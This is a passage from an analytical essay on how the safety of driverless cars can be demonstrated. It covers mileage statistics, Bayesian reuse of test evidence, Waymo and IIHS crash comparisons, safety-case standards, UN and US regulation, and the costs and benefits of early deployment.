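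Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour is further out of reach. Demonstrating it requires 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, which is 7.5 billion miles at 25 mph. Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and would need 72 years at that pace. If "failure" means a death, the human rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour at 25 mph, or 34 times the target.

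On an engineers' mailing list in 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called such calculations "silly" because they assume so few cars. He pointed out that 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would cover one of Kalra and Paddock's distances in 14 years instead of 400. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can demonstrate before a car receives permission for mass use. Aviation regulators can see that most types of airliner have been safe, but it is hard to predict whether a new type will be.

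### Old miles and new software

This arithmetic assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, but an automated car changes with every software release. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives a new release every five weeks. Each version then covers 10 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 22 times the human rate.

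Miles driven on earlier software still provide some evidence about the current version, because most of the software stays the same. But it is hard to calculate how much, since a change in one part can alter behaviour in another. Before August 2025, Waymo's priority-vehicle features had not made its cars pass stopped school buses. Then a release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements led some of them to pass stopped buses. More miles on the older version would not have revealed this problem.

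*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) tries to estimate how much old evidence is worth when a car moves to a new operating area. In its numerical example, adverse situations make up 9 per cent of scenarios in the new area and 14 per cent in the old one. Even so, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area replace only about 120 in the new one. The old scenarios count only because the assessor assumes the car is probably no worse in the new area. That assumption would be harder to justify after a retraining with unknown side effects.

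The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which lets assessors count what they knew before the test. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that earlier mileage calculations left this knowledge out, although a vehicle's design may give strong reason to expect it to be safe. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then assumes the worst case consistent with them.

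Strigini writes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". In a simplified example, an assessor allows only two possibilities: the car has practically no chance of a fatal crash, or it is exactly as deadly as human drivers. If she starts out 90 per cent confident that the car is safe, 56 million miles without a death raise her confidence to 95 per cent, a quarter of the distance the rule of three requires. If she starts out only 50 per cent confident, she needs about 220 million miles, almost the full distance. Proofs and tests can therefore reduce the mileage a car needs, but only if they justify high confidence before the driving begins.

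### What the road record shows

Waymo has by far the most informative record, partly because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. The human benchmark has the same mix of places, days and hours as Waymo's driving. This matters because the share of Waymo's driving done overnight is four times that of the average human driver. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates on surface streets are 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends.

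Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes and airbag-deployment crashes in every period. For serious or fatal injuries, the difference was statistically significant only between midnight and 4 a.m. and on weekday evenings after 8 p.m. According to the company's summary, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), the cars were involved in 359 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo acknowledges that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. At the 2022 national rate for human drivers, about 1.7 deaths would be expected over 127 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have an 18 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death.

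The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has made a more independent comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Waymo was involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

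The Waymo figure is based on 64 crashes, and the institute's announcement gives no confidence interval. If the crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare events, and the human rate is treated as exact, the 95 per cent interval is about 49 to 82 crashes, or a reduction of 60 to 76 per cent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

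Besides chance, the choice of which crashes to count adds uncertainty. Companies must report far smaller incidents than most people would report to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all companies, 22 per cent of the crashes met that test. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, used a language model to apply a similar test to the same set of crashes, and about 27 per cent met it. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the total would be 79 instead of 64, and the reduction would be 61 per cent. The total would have to reach about 203 to erase the difference. The finding that Waymo had fewer crashes is therefore much more secure than the exact percentage reduction.

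Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang estimates that nobody was on board in about half of the driverless crashes. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66 per cent of comparable human ones. When Jang counted only automated cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Exposing fewer people to crashes is a benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving. Empty cars probably also explain some of the 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes per mile that Teoh and colleagues report.

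Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also hit them from behind 40 per cent less often, which would be surprising if the cars were constantly braking for obstacles that weren't there.

People also disagree about which drivers and cars robotaxis should be compared with. The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, and many old cars. CleanTechnica notes that a fairer test of the technology would use recent cars with good driver-assistance features. If a robotaxi ride replaces a typical trip, the average driver is the right benchmark for whether it makes the streets safer today. A person choosing between a robotaxi and driving a new car sober needs a comparison with sober drivers in new cars, which neither study provides.

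Crash counts also leave out harm that involves no collision. A Waymo that delays an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in them. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA warned of "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). Cities would need to count such events separately, along with all the emergency scenes and stopped buses that the cars encountered.

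### A record for the whole service

Waymo's road record measures the combined effect of everything the company does to keep its cars from crashing, including the learned driver and its checker, the maps, the remote staff, the maintenance, and the choice of where and when to operate. It doesn't show how much each contributes.

Two very different designs could have the same record. In one, the learned driver proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the checker stops 99 per cent of those proposals. In the other, the driver does so once in 10 hours and the checker stops 99.99 per cent. Each design lets through one dangerous proposal in 100,000 hours. If a flawed update makes the checker stop only about half of the dangerous proposals, the first design lets one through about every 2,000 hours and the second about every 20.

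Even a perfect record would provide little information about a checker that is rarely needed. At 25 mph, 127 million miles take about 5.1 million hours. If the learned driver makes one dangerous proposal every 10,000 hours, there would be about 508 for the checker to stop. If it stopped them all, the rule of three would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than 0.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the software stayed the same for all those miles.

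Some of Waymo's published miles may also predate its validation layer. Because disabling that layer on public roads would be reckless, engineers could measure its effect by replaying recorded drives in simulation with and without it, as *Mosaic* did on its benchmark. For a deployed car, the result would be only as reliable as the simulated reactions of other road users.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

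A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers break a broad claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a proof, a test or a measurement.

Suppose a developer claims that a car will hit a stationary obstacle in its lane no more than once in 10⁸ hours. A proof shows that the car stops in time if it detects the obstacle early enough and the brakes and road grip perform as assumed. Track tests cover the brakes, so the remaining claim is that the car detects the obstacle early enough. If the car meets such an obstacle once every 100 hours, its perception system can miss no more than one in a million.

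By the rule of three, the developer needs 3 million detections without a miss. Collecting these on the road would take 3 × 10⁸ hours, the same as testing the original claim directly. Breaking up the claim therefore saves time only if the developer can present obstacles faster than they occur on the road. With staged or recorded scenes that present one obstacle a minute, the test takes 50,000 hours, which several computers can share. But the scenes have to represent the obstacles the car will really meet, and only road driving can establish whether they do.

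A second detection channel could reduce the testing much further. If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the developer needs only about 3,000 test obstacles for each. As the two-channel calculation showed, assuming independence can be a serious mistake when the channels share perception errors, so the safety case needs separate evidence that their failures are independent.

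Four standards cover different parts of such a case.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | hazards from malfunctions in electronics and software | the main computer fails during a lane change |
| ISO 21448 | hazards without a malfunction, from limits of the design or foreseeable misuse | perception mistakes a frontal impact for a side impact |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | errors particular to AI components | the training data contain too few people in dark clothes |
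| UL 4600 | the safety case for the autonomous vehicle as a whole, including its operation | remote staff cannot keep up during a power failure |

ISO 26262 limits dangerous random hardware failures in its most demanding class to 10⁻⁸ an hour. Engineers can calculate this rate from the known failure rates of components, but they have no comparable figures for a neural network processing an unfamiliar scene. That problem falls largely under ISO 21448, which directs developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk from them. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on data, training and monitoring.

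These standards allow a hybrid architecture without requiring one. ISO 26262 lets developers divide a strict safety requirement between redundant components if they can show the components are sufficiently independent. This is one way to require most of the proof for a checker and less for the learned driver. An assessment under UL 4600 covers whether the safety case is complete and well supported, and whether the operator keeps checking it against experience on the road. If remote staff are slower than the safety case assumes, the developer has to revise it even if no crash has occurred.

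### UN and US rules

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, the rules also call for simulation, track and real-world tests, and monitoring after deployment.

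The binding regulation that the forum voted for is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated it on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185, a provisional number. It takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. Autonomous Vehicle International calls the safety standards "outcome-focused", which suggests that manufacturers may choose their own architecture as long as they can defend it. None of these accounts mentions a required checker or fallback controller. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, regards the rules as a beginning and not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

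The United States has no performance standard for automated driving yet. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that existing federal standards mainly assume a human driver. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first such standards (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). It also gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The announcement does not mention a required architecture. US law requires federal standards to use objective tests, which favours standards for measurable behaviour, such as stopping for a dummy at a given speed, over rules about how work is divided within the software.

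Such a standard could still test the functions a trusted core is meant to perform. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA proposes that manufacturers demonstrate how a car responds when emergency directions conflict with ordinary traffic rules or when the car's confidence drops, and what a remote operator may authorise. A regulator could test all of this without inspecting the code, but only in the situations chosen for the tests.

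### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) argue that waiting for near-perfect automated cars would lead to more deaths. They compared allowing the cars into general use once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, partly because the cars improve faster once many of them are on the road. In some futures, it saved hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades.

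The weak point is the condition that the cars are already 10 per cent safer, because the proof needed to justify mass deployment could come only from deploying them on that scale. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a 10 per cent improvement on the 2022 death rate would take about 42 billion miles of driving. At its October 2025 pace, Waymo's fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far. If automated cars drove a tenth of all US miles, they would cover the distance in about seven weeks, but crashes involving them would kill roughly 500 people in that time, even if the cars were 10 per cent safer.

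If automated cars drove a tenth of US miles, they would save about 430 lives a year if they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and cause about 430 more deaths if they were 10 per cent more dangerous. Supporters of early deployment can argue that engineers would soon correct a bad system, whereas human driving improves slowly. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes the head of the association of state highway safety offices as complaining that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. Early deployment also raises an ethical question, which Strigini mentions without answering, about transferring risk between future and current users. A pedestrian hit by an immature car gains nothing from its later improvement. A bad early deployment can also cause the delay that its supporters want to avoid, as Cruise's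 did.

Staged deployment reduces the conflict. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company begins with little driving and expands as safe operation justifies stronger predictions. A system ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over its first 22 million miles, so a record with no deaths would make such a high rate unlikely. Injuries and near misses would usually give an earlier warning. Each expansion exposes more people, but to a risk that the previous stage has already limited. A major software change should send the fleet back a stage, though companies have an obvious reason to resist the delay.

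Waymo's injury record is now strong enough that holding its service back until someone proves it safe would probably leave more people hurt. That conclusion doesn't extend to its competitors, because the record comes from Waymo's cars, driven in its cities under its procedures. A company that publishes no driverless mileage is asking the public to accept the risk of an early start without the data needed to judge whether it should continue.
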